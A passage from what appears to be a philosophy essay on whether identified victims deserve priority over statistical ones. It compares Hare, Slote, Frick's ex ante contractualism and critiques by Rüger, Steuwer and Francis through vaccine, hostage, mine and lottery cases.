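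Caspar Hare concedes more to those opponents. His *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012) begins with cases where doing wrong means wronging a particular person, as when I ignore your SOS. Hare says the essay is about whether people who don't give to charity can console themselves with the thought that no person is worse off as a result. That thought is most tempting when there is no fact about whom a donation would have saved.

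Żuradzki reports that Hare does see a moral difference in such cases. In the earlier example, Alice and one of four other women will die unless rescued, and the rescuer can save only one of the two. Saving Alice raises her chance of survival from zero to 100%. Saving the other woman raises each of the four women's chances from 75% to 100%. Hare thinks that, other things being equal, doing something very good for one person is better than doing something fairly good for each of four, so the rescuer should save Alice.

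But Hare also holds that two "merely statistical" people have a stronger claim to our help than one identified person does. He therefore lets identification break a tie when one life is at stake on each side, but not outweigh a second death. In the mine item, his view favours the roof supports, which prevent two expected deaths, over the rescue of one miner. A model that switched to rescuing the trapped miner would be wrong by Hare's standard.

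One can also show equal concern for everyone without adding up claims. In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare (2016) defends doing what is best in expectation for everybody. He argues that it is fine to act in one individual's expected interests, and that many such acts may together make up an act towards a group. This principle doesn't settle the mine case, because what is best for the trapped miner is not best for the workers.

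If we may add up different people's claims, the equal-worth argument rules out favouring someone for being "identified" in any of the four senses. If we may not, it still rules out favouring Tom Reyes because we know his name, and it gives no reason to prefer one sick child to eight, since each of the eight has as strong a claim as the one. It does not rule out giving priority to someone whose risk is concentrated. For settled identity, the result depends on whether we count risk on the managers' evidence or objective risk. On the managers' evidence, each worker has the same claim whether the roof is weak or two names are in a sealed envelope. But objectively, once the names are in the envelope, two workers are doomed and the rest are safe, so their claims differ.

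### Mistakes by a person's own standards

A critic can avoid the dispute about adding claims by appealing to what people themselves think. Small and colleagues call it "straightforwardly normative" from a utilitarian perspective to value lives equally, but they do not base their charge of bias on utilitarianism. They say that we cannot conclude that people give too much to identified victims or too little to statistical ones, since there is no correct price for a life, and that the bias is "simply that people care inconsistently".

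People may treat two victims differently when they consider them separately, but treat them alike when they see both cases together, or withdraw the preference after reflection. If the later judgment better represents their standards, the earlier one was a mistake by those standards. There is some evidence for this pattern. Most of Jenni and Loewenstein's participants thought a described and an anonymous victim equally important when they compared the two, and people gave less to Rokia after learning about the effect.

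However, treating two cases differently is inconsistent only if the person thinks they are alike in the respects that matter. Someone who believes in helping those in the greatest danger first can favour the watchman every time without contradicting herself.

A side-by-side judgment is also not always the better one. Comparison helps when a fact is hard to interpret alone. A reader who learns that a programme will save 25 people may not know whether that is many until she sees what another programme would achieve. But comparison can also draw attention to what the options share and away from what only one of them has. Suppose a nurse has promised to sit with one of four patients tonight, then sees a chart showing that all four have equal pain scores. She may conclude that they all have the same claim on her, because the chart doesn't record her promise. In the mine item, the number of expected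 deaths is the only quantity both options share, so showing them together encourages people to count deaths. Seeing both cases also doesn't always remove a preference, as Jenni and Loewenstein found with the size of the reference group.

The evidence about reflection is also hard to interpret. The lesson about Baby Jessica included no argument for putting such victims first, which a fuller test would have included. Small and colleagues had also predicted that the lesson would only reduce gifts to Rokia, because they thought deliberate thinking could suppress sympathy but not create it. If they were right, the lesson may have reduced sympathy without revealing participants' standards. And since the large replications found almost no effect of identification, there may be little inconsistency for reflection to correct.

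This argument is most convincing for description, since hardly anyone who sees the two cases together thinks a victim matters more because their age and job were published. It is somewhat convincing for number, because Kogut and Ritov found that people gave more to a single child than to a group only when they judged the cases separately. The only such evidence on settled identity is the pair of yoghurt scenarios, where blame may explain the result, and there is none on concentrated risk.

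### Preferences that come from feelings

A third argument is about where the preference comes from. Żuradzki cites the psychologist Joshua Greene as seeing no rational basis for distinguishing identified from unidentified people. On this account, the distinction comes from an automatic emotional response to whatever is "up-close and personal". The argument assumes that vividness produces the preference and is not a moral reason. A person moved by vividness would feel the same pull whether or not the victim had a stronger claim, so her preference doesn't show who should come first.

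*Poverty, Distance and Two Dimensions of Ethics* contains a parallel argument about people who are far away. Distance makes us much less inclined to act, but it doesn't change what people need or their moral claim on us.

Small and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on punishment that strengthens the argument. People felt angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones and punished them more severely, and the extra anger accounted for the extra punishment. A wrongdoer does not deserve a harsher penalty just because he has been identified. If identification increases anger as well as sympathy, it seems to intensify feelings in general rather than help people notice who most needs help.

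The direct evidence on giving is weaker. In the Rokia experiment, the correlation between how strongly people felt and how much they gave was 0.55 among those who read about her without the lesson, and between 0.33 and 0.39 in the other three groups. With only about 30 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

Even if the preference comes from feeling, it may still be correct. Someone who refuses to cross a bridge because of a nightmare was right to stay off it if an engineer later finds cracks, even though the nightmare was no evidence of them. Stefánsson takes this view of the trapped miner. He allows that people may often favour identified victims because of faulty statistical reasoning, or because they prefer present rewards to future ones merely for being present. But he thinks the preference is in many cases justified, on grounds that the people who have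 it may never have considered.

The causal argument undermines one defence of giving identified victims priority, which is that most people feel it is right. It doesn't refute a defence that gives independent reasons. It also doesn't show which reaction needs correcting. People's concern for the identified victim may be appropriate, and their mistake may be that they feel too little for the thousands whom a statistic represents.

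The argument works well against responding to names, ages and photographs, and it may also explain why a single face holds people's attention better than eight. But defenders of priority mostly mean something else by identification. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), Norman Daniels counts an injured passenger in a wrecked car as identified even if we don't know the passenger's name. Small and Loewenstein found that people gave more to a recipient whom a card had already picked out, and they suspected an emotional cause. The argument applies to settled identity only if they were right about that cause. It does not apply to someone who favours the watchman because his risk is 90%.

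### Slote's defence of empathy

All of this assumes that feelings are at best a guide to moral reasons that exist independently of them. The philosopher Michael Slote denies this. In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy*, he argues that an act is right or wrong depending on whether it shows a caring or an uncaring attitude, and that empathy is central to this kind of caring. He applied the theory to identified and statistical victims in a chapter of Cohen, Daniels and Eyal's 2015 volume. We empathize more with people we can pick out than with statistics, and Slote takes this as a reason to think that the distinction matters morally. On his view, leaving the miner behind the rockfall would be worse than leaving a roof unsupported because it would show a greater failure of care.

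If Slote is right, the causal argument fails, because it treats as a distortion what he considers the source of the moral difference. His theory also explains why abandoning a man knocking behind the rock seems callous in a way that postponing maintenance does not.

Slote's critics have questioned whether empathy gives such a clear answer. Cottingham (2010), in *Empathy and Ethics*, traces the idea to the Golden Rule, under which we imagine ourselves in another person's place. We can do that for the trapped miner and also for a worker who will be lying under a fallen roof next spring. Annette Baier objects that Slote pays surprisingly little attention to conflicting sympathies and does not make clear whether we can empathise only with present people. Both points matter in the mine, where the rescuers must weigh a man they can hear against people whose accident has not yet happened.

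Another difficulty is that empathy also favours people who resemble us, and the slightly lower offers for Russian children in Majumder and colleagues' replication may be an example. Slote could say that a fully empathic person would not distinguish between nationalities, but he would then need to explain why she should still distinguish the trapped miner from the workers. If he answers that the miner faces a much higher risk, the risk justifies giving the miner priority, and empathy only helps us notice it.

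Slote's theory could justify responding to settled identity and concentrated risk when they make a person's danger immediate to us. Unlike the additive view and contractualism, it might also justify responding to how a person is described, since a photograph can arouse empathy without changing anyone's risk. A donor would then owe more to a sick child whose picture the charity enclosed than to an equally sick child whose picture it left out. To avoid that result, Slote would have to say that a caring person corrects for the photograph.

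## Ex ante contractualism and complaints discounted by probability

Slote defends priority for identified people by appealing to empathy. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Johann Frick (2015) defends it in some cases without appealing to feelings. He starts from the contractualist idea that we must be able to justify an act to each person separately, and asks what each person could complain of before anyone knows the outcome.

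Contractualists need such an account because nearly every act is risky. Fried (2012) points out in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that even someone who aims a gun at your head and pulls the trigger is not certain to hurt you, since the gun may misfire. Ordinary activities impose smaller risks on huge numbers of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until a blameless driver kills him while he is walking his dog. Judged ex post, his complaint against allowing people to drive is that he died, and nobody could complain as strongly about a ban on cars. Ex post contractualism therefore seems to forbid driving and any other useful activity that will eventually kill someone.

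Scanlon defended ex post contractualism in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) and tried to avoid this result by requiring only a reasonable level of precaution. He later changed his mind. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, notes that Scanlon credited an early version of Frick's article for the change. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, counts him as a supporter of the ex ante view since 2013.

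### Three vaccines

On Frick's view, we measure a person's complaint by multiplying each harm she might suffer by its probability. A 0.1% risk of death gives her a complaint one-thousandth as strong as certain death would. We then choose the option whose strongest individual complaint is weakest.

Frick's main example is Mass Vaccination. A virus will kill one million children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one kind of vaccine. Rüger combines two versions of the example into a choice among three vaccines. To compare them, he assigns a value of 10 to a life in full health, 8 to a life with one paralysed leg and 0 to death.

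| Vaccine | Result | Expected well-being of each child | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | Each child has a 0.1% risk of death and otherwise stays healthy | 9.99 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 known children die because of their genes, and the rest stay healthy | 0 for the 1,000, 10 for the rest | 1,000 |

Between vaccines 1 and 3, both forms of contractualism favour vaccine 1. A doomed child loses 8 points if we choose vaccine 3, while any other child loses 2 if we choose vaccine 1. The doomed child's loss is 8 rather than 10 because with vaccine 1 she would have lived with a paralysed leg. Rüger thinks Frick overlooked this detail, but it doesn't change the result.

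Ex ante and ex post contractualism disagree about vaccines 1 and 2. Ex ante, vaccine 2 is 1.99 points better for every child, so nobody has a complaint against it. Ex post, some children will almost certainly have died, because the chance that all million survive is 0.999 to the power of 1,000,000, a decimal point followed by more than 400 zeros. Each child who dies under vaccine 2 loses 8 points compared with vaccine 1, while no child would lose more than 2 points under vaccine 1 compared with vaccine 2, so ex post contractualists must choose vaccine 1.

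An ex ante contractualist choosing between vaccines 2 and 3 compares the doomed child's loss of 9.99 points with a loss of 0.01 for each of the others, and chooses vaccine 2. Because children will die with either vaccine, Rüger expects an ex post contractualist to be indifferent. On the additive view, vaccines 2 and 3 are equally good, because each gives the million children a total of 9.99 million points, compared with 8 million for vaccine 1.

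| View | Ranking of the vaccines |
|---|---|
| Additive | 2 and 3 equal, then 1 |
| Ex post contractualism | 1, then 2 and 3 about equal |
| Ex ante contractualism | 2, then 1, then 3 |

Only the ex ante view distinguishes vaccine 2 from vaccine 3, and Frick thinks this is an advantage. Vaccine 2 gives every child an excellent chance of survival, while vaccine 3 leaves 1,000 particular children with no chance. With vaccine 2, "we know that someone will die", whereas with vaccine 3, "there is someone whom we know will die". Frick calls the victims of vaccine 2 *luckless* and the victims of vaccine 3 *doomed*.

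### The argument from a single child

Why should prospects matter more than outcomes? Suppose that Ann is the only child with the virus, and that we care only about what is best for her. Vaccine 1 would give her 8 points for certain. Vaccine 2 would give her

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

points on average. We should choose vaccine 2, and that remains true even if a paralysed leg is only a small loss, as long as life with it is worth less than 9.99.

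We can add a second child in the same position, then a third, until there are a million. Vaccine 2 is better for each child, and no child's gain makes another worse off. If we choose it and Ann dies, we can tell her parents that we did what was best for her given everything we knew. We couldn't say that if we had chosen vaccine 1. Frick derives the *ex ante Pareto principle* from this argument: if one option has higher expected utility for every person than any other option, we should choose it.

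An ex post contractualist might reply that the million-child case is different because someone is certain to die. Frick answers with the example of Clara, a child who chooses vaccine 2 for herself and has no reason to complain if she is unlucky. He finds it odd that she would gain a strong complaint merely because many other children took similar gambles, since their results don't affect hers.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, adds an example in which the size of the group makes an even odder difference. A pollutant will cause each of 40 million Californians to lose a little finger. A chemical would prevent this but give each of them an independent one in 40 million risk of death. In Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, the chance that anyone will die is just over 1%. In the whole state it is 63%. If we discount the victim's complaint by the chance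 that someone will die, as Otsuka proposes, then in the county it might be weaker than a complaint about a lost finger, but in the whole state it might be stronger. Each county could then permissibly use the chemical but the state government could not, although every resident would face the same choice between losing a finger and taking a tiny risk of death.

These examples make a good case for judging by prospects when everyone's prospects improve, but they don't show that a good prospect answers every complaint. If Ann dies from a risk that was worth taking, her family may still seem entitled to compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain this entitlement.

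The Pareto principle also doesn't apply when people's interests already conflict, as the trapped miner's do with those of the workers under the roof. In such cases Frick compares the discounted complaints directly.

### When to measure the risk

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because it could justify rules that are in everyone's interest beforehand but greatly harm a few people later. For example, a government might choose a few citizens at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments. Before the draw, each citizen has a small chance of being selected and a large chance of benefiting from the research, so the rule may be in everyone's interest. But few people would conclude that the government may experiment on the unwilling citizens it selects.

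Frick's answer is the Decomposition Test, which requires us to justify each action separately, at the time we perform it. Holding the draw may be acceptable to everyone. But when the doctors perform the experiment, they know which person will suffer, so her complaint is no longer discounted and the policy as a whole fails.

Steuwer applies the Decomposition Test to a Second World War story that Anatol Rapoport told but could not vouch for. Pilots at an Allied air base in the South Pacific had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. The commanders could have sent only half the pilots by loading the planes with more bombs and less fuel, but those pilots would have had no way back. Drawing lots for these missions would have raised every pilot's chance of survival from 25% to 50%. The commanders rejected the plan. The test explains why they were right, since after the draw they would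 have been sending particular men to certain death.

But Steuwer then changes the story so that all the pilots take off, and neither they nor their commanders know which planes carry bombs. Pilots who discover that their planes are empty have orders to return to a different base. At take-off, every pilot has a 50% chance of survival on the evidence, so the test no longer gives Frick a clear reason to object. Steuwer finds this plan as bad as the first, because half the pilots are still doomed when they leave the ground.

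Frances Kamm gives another difficult pair of cases. Suppose that letting ambulances speed saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Many people think a city may allow this but may not forbid drivers to brake for a pedestrian in the road, even when the delay would kill five patients in the ambulance. The Decomposition Test alone doesn't explain the second judgment, because by then the patients also face certain death. Some contractualists have responded by combining ex ante and ex post complaints. Suikkanen proposes letting people object after the event both to the harms they suffered and to the risks they had to live under.

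### The lost list

Rüger uses a variant of Mass Vaccination to separate whether the victims' identities are settled from whether anyone knows them. Doctors have tested all one million children and found that a vaccine will fail exactly 1,000 of them because of their genes. Before anyone sees the names, the computer system breaks down and the list is lost. This resembles the case of the two workers named in the sealed envelope, except that here nobody can find out the names.

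On the evidence, each child has a 0.1% risk of death. The expected utility is 9.99, the same as for vaccine 2, so Frick's theory implies that we may choose this vaccine over vaccine 1. Frick discusses a similar case, in which a very expensive test could identify the doomed children. He thinks we may give the vaccine without testing, because there are reasonable limits to what we must spend on finding out more about each child. Rüger infers that Frick must also allow giving the vaccine when finding out is impossible.

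Now suppose a technician restores the list an hour before the vaccinations begin. The vaccine will still fail in the same 1,000 children with the gene, but we now know who they are, so their complaints have full strength. On Frick's view, we must switch to vaccine 1 and leave all million children with a paralysed leg.

Rüger thinks the restored list should make no difference. He imagines two vaccines of this kind, each of which will fail a different unknown group of 1,000 children. Both lists of these children are lost, so we have no reason to prefer either vaccine and choose one at random. Then someone restores the list for the vaccine we chose. Rüger thinks switching vaccines would arbitrarily favour the children on that list over the 1,000 still unidentified children whom the other vaccine would fail.

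Frick's supporters can reply that the switch isn't arbitrary, because on the evidence it takes 1,000 children from certain death to a tiny risk at most and gives each of the others a tiny risk. They preferred vaccine 2 to vaccine 3 for the same reason. Anyone who accepts that reason there should accept it here, so Rüger's example mainly persuades people who already doubt that knowing the victims matters.

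A more awkward consequence arises when an official can choose whether to read the list. If she deletes it unread, then on her evidence the risk is still spread over the million children, and the vaccine still seems permissible. Frick's remark about reasonable limits suggests an answer, since reading a list takes almost no effort and her ignorance would be no excuse. But this explains only why she should read it, not why the children on a list that really is lost should have weaker complaints than they would have had if the computer had worked.

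Sophia Reibetanz Moreau raised the same worry in 1998 with a case that Suikkanen recounts. One of 100 labourers about to till a field will certainly hit an unexploded landmine. Only you can operate the detector, but going out in bad weather will give you pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the labourer's injury. If pneumonia counts as 1, each labourer's ex ante complaint is 1% of 10, or 0.1, so on the ex ante view you may stay in bed. Reibetanz Moreau argues that the complaint should count as 10, because we know that someone will suffer the injury and it is irrelevant who.

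### Twenty-six glass boxes

Rüger uses a second case to test what happens when spreading the risk, as judged on the evidence, favours killing someone. A villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 made of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You must choose whether he fires one shot at the ordinary glass box, killing the hostage inside, or one shot at each of the other 25. The heavy glass would stop those bullets, but flying splinters would disfigure the hostages and permanently reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he will kill all 26.

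If you can see that Zeta is in the last box, contractualists of both kinds will save her. Her complaint against dying is far stronger than any other hostage's complaint against losing half a point, and contractualists don't add the smaller complaints together.

Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque, and that neither you nor the hostages know who is in the last one. Each hostage has a one in 26 chance of being there. The expected utility for each is then:

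- 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52 if the villain fires at the 25 heavy boxes
- 1/26 × 0 + 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62 if he fires at the last box

The second option is better for every hostage in advance. The ex ante Pareto principle therefore implies that you should let the villain kill the person in the last box to spare the others a minor injury.

The result depends on the number of hostages. Firing at the last box costs one person 10 points, while firing at the others costs each of them 0.5. The two options are equally good in advance when there are 20 people behind heavy glass, and with any more than 20, the ex ante view favours killing the person in the last box. The additive view changes its verdict at exactly the same point. This is no coincidence. When everyone is equally likely to end up in each position, each person's expected utility is the total utility divided by the number of people:

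expected utility for each person = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

When everyone faces the same risks and benefits, the option with the highest total is also best in advance for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general worry that in such cases ex ante contractualism will collapse into utilitarianism in practice. The two views can differ only when the evidence gives different people different prospects, as it does once you see Zeta.

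One reply is that the hostages don't have equal chances, because someone is already in the last box and will certainly die if the villain fires at it. Frick can't use this reply, because by "probability" he means probability on the evidence, and he argues that objective chance makes no moral difference. He also needs this position to permit vaccination when an expensive test could have identified the doomed children.

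Frick could instead accept the result. His article is subtitled "How to count the numbers without aggregating", which the glass boxes illustrate. Adding hostages lowers each one's chance of being in the last box, from about 4.8% with 21 hostages to 3.8% with 26, but it doesn't create a larger combined complaint against disfigurement. You never have to weigh one hostage's interests against another's, because on the evidence they all want the same thing.

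Rüger objects that nobody's harm gets smaller as the number of hostages grows. The person in the last box still loses everything, and the others still lose half a point each. He quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that if two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody feels twice the pain. He thinks that letting the number of minor injuries affect whether someone dies is the kind of aggregation contractualists set out to avoid. But he concedes that his objection partly assumes what he wants to prove, since someone who thinks prospects are what matter won't be troubled by the verdict.

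### Settled identity without knowledge

Steuwer defends a version of ex ante contractualism that uses objective chances to avoid both results. He begins with two cases adapted from Otsuka. In the first, a comet is bringing a deadly pathogen to the United States, and the government has two ways to stop it. One will cause Bob Johnson of Florida to lose his leg. The other will release dust over California that will kill the one resident, out of 40 million, who has a certain genetic predisposition, and nobody knows who that is. In the second case, a giant roulette wheel replaces the dust and kills one Californian by a truly random process.

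On the evidence, every Californian has the same one in 40 million risk in both cases. But in the first, one particular person already has the predisposition and faces certain death. Steuwer thinks her complaint has its full strength and outweighs Bob's. In the second, no particular Californian is doomed before the wheel spins, so the government may use it to save Bob's leg. This view gives the same verdict in Rüger's cases whether the list is lost or restored, and whether the boxes are clear or opaque.

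He argues mainly that contractualists ask whether an act is *justifiable* to each person, which doesn't require anyone to deliver the justification. They already consider complaints that nobody has voiced, so they should also consider the complaint of a person nobody can name. He illustrates the danger of ignoring such complaints with a doctor who has two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. She knows that one has disease x and the other disease y, but not which has which, and she must give both the same treatment. If she thinks of them by name, each has an even chance of either disease, and their interests seem to coincide. But she knows that any treatment that favours one disease will benefit one patient at the other's expense.

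This also gives Steuwer an answer to the argument from a single child. When the list is lost, a guardian who cared only about Ann might agree to the vaccine. But if Ann is on the list, he agrees only because he doesn't know a relevant fact. With vaccine 2, if the risk is truly random, there is no such fact for him to learn, so his agreement counts.

A drawback of Steuwer's view is that whether we may use a vaccine can depend on the biology of its failure. Two vaccines might each kill one child in 1,000, one through a random mutation and the other through an inherited gene. Steuwer accepts the difference because only the victim of the mutation ever had a real chance of survival. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist and thinks a moral theory is weaker if it depends on them. If every objective chance is zero or one, all victims are doomed, and Steuwer's view would rule out vaccine 2 in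 favour of vaccine 1, as the ex post view does.

The table shows whether three changes to a vaccine would alter the verdict when the alternative is vaccine 1.

| Change | Additive | Ex post | Frick | Steuwer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We learn the names of doomed children we could already pick out | no | no | no | no |
| Someone restores the lost list | no | no | yes | no |
| A random risk becomes a genetic one, with the victims unknown | no | no | no | yes |

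### When a name carries information

On Frick's view, a name matters only if learning it changes what we know about who bears the risk. Patient numbers would do as well if the doctors could match them to children. Steuwer objects that Frick doesn't explain what identifying someone requires. This matters in the case of the opaque boxes, where you can point to the last box and say that whoever is inside will die. Rüger assumes in the calculation that pointing to the box is not enough to identify the person inside.

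The same question arises in the mine case. In the original item, the trapped miner is not one of the 1,000 workers, so learning his name changes nobody's risk. But suppose the mine employs 1,001 people, and head office knows that one of them is trapped but not which one. The roof supports would protect the other 1,000. On head office's evidence, a rescue gives each employee about a 0.1% chance of being the person saved, while the supports lower each employee's risk of death by about 0.2 percentage points. On that evidence, the supports give every employee, including the trapped man, a better chance of survival than the rescue does.

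If a roll call shows that Tom Reyes is missing, he will certainly die without a rescue, while each of the others has only a 0.2% risk. Frick's view now favours the rescue. The verdict changed because head office learned which worker was trapped, and learning only his employee number would have had the same effect. But the workers above ground knew all along that they weren't trapped, so whether the verdict should change at the roll call also depends on whose evidence we use to measure the risk.

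## Why the trapped miner might come first

Once everyone knows which miner is trapped, it no longer matters whose evidence we use. The choice is between one man in great danger and many people in slight danger. Frick uses a case called Miners to argue that the one man should come first. As Rüger describes it, a miner named Jones is trapped in a shaft and will die unless we pay for a costly rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for the 100 other people who will ever work there, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. That would save 100 × 0.02 = 2 lives in expectation. The roof supports in the mine item would also save two lives in expectation, but among 1,000 workers.

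The argument for rescuing Jones has three premises:

1. Someone who will certainly die without our help has a stronger claim to it than someone whose risk of death we could cut from 3% to 1%.
2. Each of the 100 workers has the same claim that she would have if she were the only worker.
3. We should satisfy the strongest individual claim, without adding different people's claims together.

So we should rescue Jones. In his 2015 chapter *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, Frick also examines Brock and Wikler's argument from equal worth against such priority.

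### What makes Jones's claim stronger

The first premise is hard to deny. Rüger agrees that we should save Ann from certain death rather than cut Bob's risk of death from 3% to 1%. The additive view implies the same, since Ann stands to gain 50 times as much as Bob.

The strength of Jones's claim depends on how much the rescue improves his chances. If the rescue had an even chance of success, his claim would be half as strong, though still 25 times as strong as each worker's. If it had a 2% chance, his claim would only equal each of theirs, and a contractualist who lets numbers break ties would choose the 100 workers. A test item therefore has to include the rescue's chance of success.

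Rüger objects that the argument favours Jones because his claim is stronger, not because he is identified. It would give the same priority to a man in the shaft whose name nobody knew, and none to a worker whose photograph we had seen but whose risk would fall by only two points. Rüger concludes that Frick has not defended priority for identified people in general. He thinks Frick needs that general priority to explain why it should matter whether we can see who is in the last glass box.

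He is right that the argument covers little, but the objection doesn't affect its conclusion about Jones. In the mine item, it is the change from concentrated to spread risk that could justify a different verdict.

### Does having colleagues strengthen a worker's claim?

Ex post contractualists reject the second premise. If we rescue Jones and two workers later die, each of them will have had as much at stake as Jones. Scanlon lets numbers break ties between equally strong complaints, so Frick thinks the ex post view commits us to letting Jones die. He objects, as he did with Clara's vaccine, that other people's risks can't make a weak claim like Bob's as strong as Ann's. He thinks ex post contractualists are combining the deaths of different people in different possible futures into one large complaint.

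Rüger replies that adding up risks is different from adding up headaches. Suppose we could spend the money on a lifetime's supply of aspirin for workers who get headaches from the stuffy air. No single worker would suffer all the headaches the aspirin prevents. But when many people bear a small risk of death, one of them may die, and that person suffers the whole loss.

He also denies that the ex post view clearly favours the workers, because two expected deaths are not two certain ones. Let N be the number of workers whom the safety measures would save, and suppose that their risks are independent. Then

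P(N = 2) = (100 × 99 / 2) × 0.02² × 0.98⁹⁸ ≈ 27%

P(N ≥ 2) = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹⁹ ≈ 60%

But these figures don't settle what an ex post contractualist should do. As with the roof supports, she should favour the trapped man if she counts only one possible victim's discounted complaint. She should favour the workers if she adds the discounted complaints of a second victim, a third and so on, or if she asks which side will probably have more deaths. Rüger's calculation shows that the ex post view needs a rule for uncertain numbers of victims, but it doesn't show which rule is right.

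The choice of rule matters more when the workers' risks are linked. Suppose their only danger is a collapse that would kill all 100, and the safety measures would cut its probability from 3% to 1%. The expected number of lives saved is still two, but the measures have only a 2% chance of saving anyone. An ex post contractualist who discounts complaints by the chance that there will be a victim should now rescue Jones.

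Steuwer uses a similar case to argue that ex post contractualists also sometimes favour identified people. A gas has a one in 40 million chance of killing all 40 million Californians, so one death is expected, as with the roulette wheel that kills exactly one of them. But with the gas, even the strongest complaint is tiny once it is discounted by its improbability. Ex post contractualists can add these complaints together, but then they must explain why they don't also add up the annoyance of millions of football fans who miss part of a match. If they don't add them, they must accept a risk to statistical lives that they would not accept if the victim were known. In a 2022 article that begins with another trapped miner, Steuwer argues that theories which add up only some ex post claims face a further dilemma.

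*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) gives a more precise argument for the second premise. In its example, a draw with 100 million tickets kills whoever holds the winning one. Ninety-nine million people hold one ticket each, and we can either stop the draw or spare another 99 million people a broken finger. If we don't stop it, there is a 99% chance that someone will die. Ex post views treat this like a draw in which Ted holds 99 million tickets. Most contractualists would protect Ted however many fingers were at stake, so an ex post contractualist must also stop the draw when the tickets are spread out.

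Now suppose Bill is the only person in the draw and holds a single ticket. Here we may prevent the broken fingers. We already accept comparable risks when we drive someone with a broken finger to hospital, since we might hit a pedestrian on the way. If Bill's claim is too weak to outweigh the fingers when he is alone, Francis sees no reason for it to become stronger when other people join the draw. Bill's risk hasn't changed, and no one else faces a 99% risk, as we could confirm by questioning the ticket-holders one at a time.

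Francis's rule is that the strength of a person's claim cannot depend on how many others share it. An ex post contractualist can reject this rule, but it is the usual explanation of why a million headaches don't outweigh a death, so she would need a different explanation.

### Twenty expected deaths

If a worker's claim doesn't grow with the number of her colleagues, and claims never add up, then the number of workers can't affect the verdict. The argument still favours Jones in Frick's version of Miners with 1,000 other workers, where the safety measures would save 20 lives in expectation. Frick thinks that his theory "goes too far" here, and that beyond some number of expected deaths, which may be higher or lower than 20, we should let Jones die. He proposes that contractualism covers only part of our duties to other people, and that we must also consider how our actions affect their well-being.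 In the larger case, rescuing Jones would lead to "a much greater loss of life".

Rüger calls this ad hoc, and points out that ex post contractualists could use the same remedy. In the vaccination case, they could say that preventing about 1,000 deaths doesn't justify leaving a million children with a paralysed leg. He also thinks a theory hardly predicts anything if its defenders can turn to another principle whenever it gives an unwelcome answer. And the remedy doesn't help with the glass boxes, where adding up well-being gives the same verdict as Frick's theory.

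Steuwer replies to part of this charge. Many philosophers who believe in rights think we may violate a right to prevent a catastrophe, even the right not to be used merely as a means. A complaint against not being rescued seems weaker than that, so it would be surprising if no number of other deaths could override it. Exceptions at high numbers are therefore familiar in non-utilitarian ethics, and Frick did not invent them to save his theory. But ex post contractualists can make the same move, so it gives us no reason to prefer the ex ante view. Frick also still needs to say roughly where the exception begins. Until he does, we can't tell what his theory implies for a case with five or ten expected deaths.

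Francis raises a different problem. The additional principle has to add up risks of death while excluding trivial harms, because if it simply added up well-being, enough headaches would outweigh a death. Francis asks why we would still need the contractualist principle if we had one that did this correctly.

Frick could answer that the contractualist principle is needed when the numbers are small. If the expected number of deaths among the workers is two, he thinks Jones's claim should prevail, whereas a principle that added up the risks of death would favour the workers. The contractualist principle is redundant only if we have already decided that Jones has no priority.

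Steuwer is willing to tolerate more statistical deaths than this. In one of his cases, the roulette wheel drops ten balls and kills ten of 40 million Californians, and the alternative is that Bob Johnson loses a leg. Steuwer thinks we may save Bob's leg, and supports this with a comparison. Most people would allow a vaccine that spares every Californian a two-month limp but carries a one in four million risk of death for each, which again means ten expected deaths. Most contractualists would also save Bob's leg before preventing any number of temporary limps. If we then put the ten statistical lives ahead of Bob's leg, our preferences go round in a circle:

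preventing the limps > saving ten statistical lives > saving one leg > preventing the limps

Steuwer avoids the circular preferences by rejecting the middle one. Francis replies that anyone who adds up only sufficiently serious claims will have circular preferences even when nothing is uncertain, so avoiding circularity can't be a decisive reason to let the ten people die.

Steuwer also replies to the victims that none of them would have been allowed to refuse to call an ambulance for Bob because of a one in four million chance that it would skid and kill her. So she can't complain that someone else declined to protect her from such a risk in order to save Bob's leg. This is a good reply when the risks are so small, but the workers in Miners face an additional one in 50 chance of death, and it is much less clear that a worker would have to accept that to save Jones.

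### Small risks to millions

Francis accepts the second premise but thinks the third leads to absurd results. He imagines a lottery that will select 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die, where we can save either those 800 people or Ted, who is otherwise certain to die. Each New Yorker has only a one in 10,000 risk, so on the standard ex ante view we should save Ted. Francis finds it unbelievable that the difference between certain death and a small risk could justify saving one person instead of 800. He then imagines a lottery that will kill a trillion people out of a quintillion. Each has a one in a million risk, and on the ex ante view we should apparently still save Ted's left hand rather than the trillion people.

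Francis starts from partial aggregation, the view that many serious harms can outweigh a more serious one but trivial harms never can. Many lost limbs might outweigh a death, but headaches could not. He extends this to risk by arguing that, because the 800 deaths outweigh Ted's, each New Yorker's small risk must count for something against Ted's certain death. He also holds that a person's claim doesn't depend on how many others share it or on whether we can satisfy their claims together. Each small risk should therefore still count if the risks are linked, so that either all eight million New Yorkers die or none do.

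He applies this to a choice between 100 Texans who are certain to die and eight million New Yorkers who have a one in 10,000 chance of all dying together. Preventing the risk to New York saves 800 lives in expectation, so Francis would protect the New Yorkers and let the Texans die, even though there is a 99.99% chance that this will save nobody. Otsuka might agree, since he cares about the expected number of deaths, but the most common ex ante and ex post views both favour saving the Texans.

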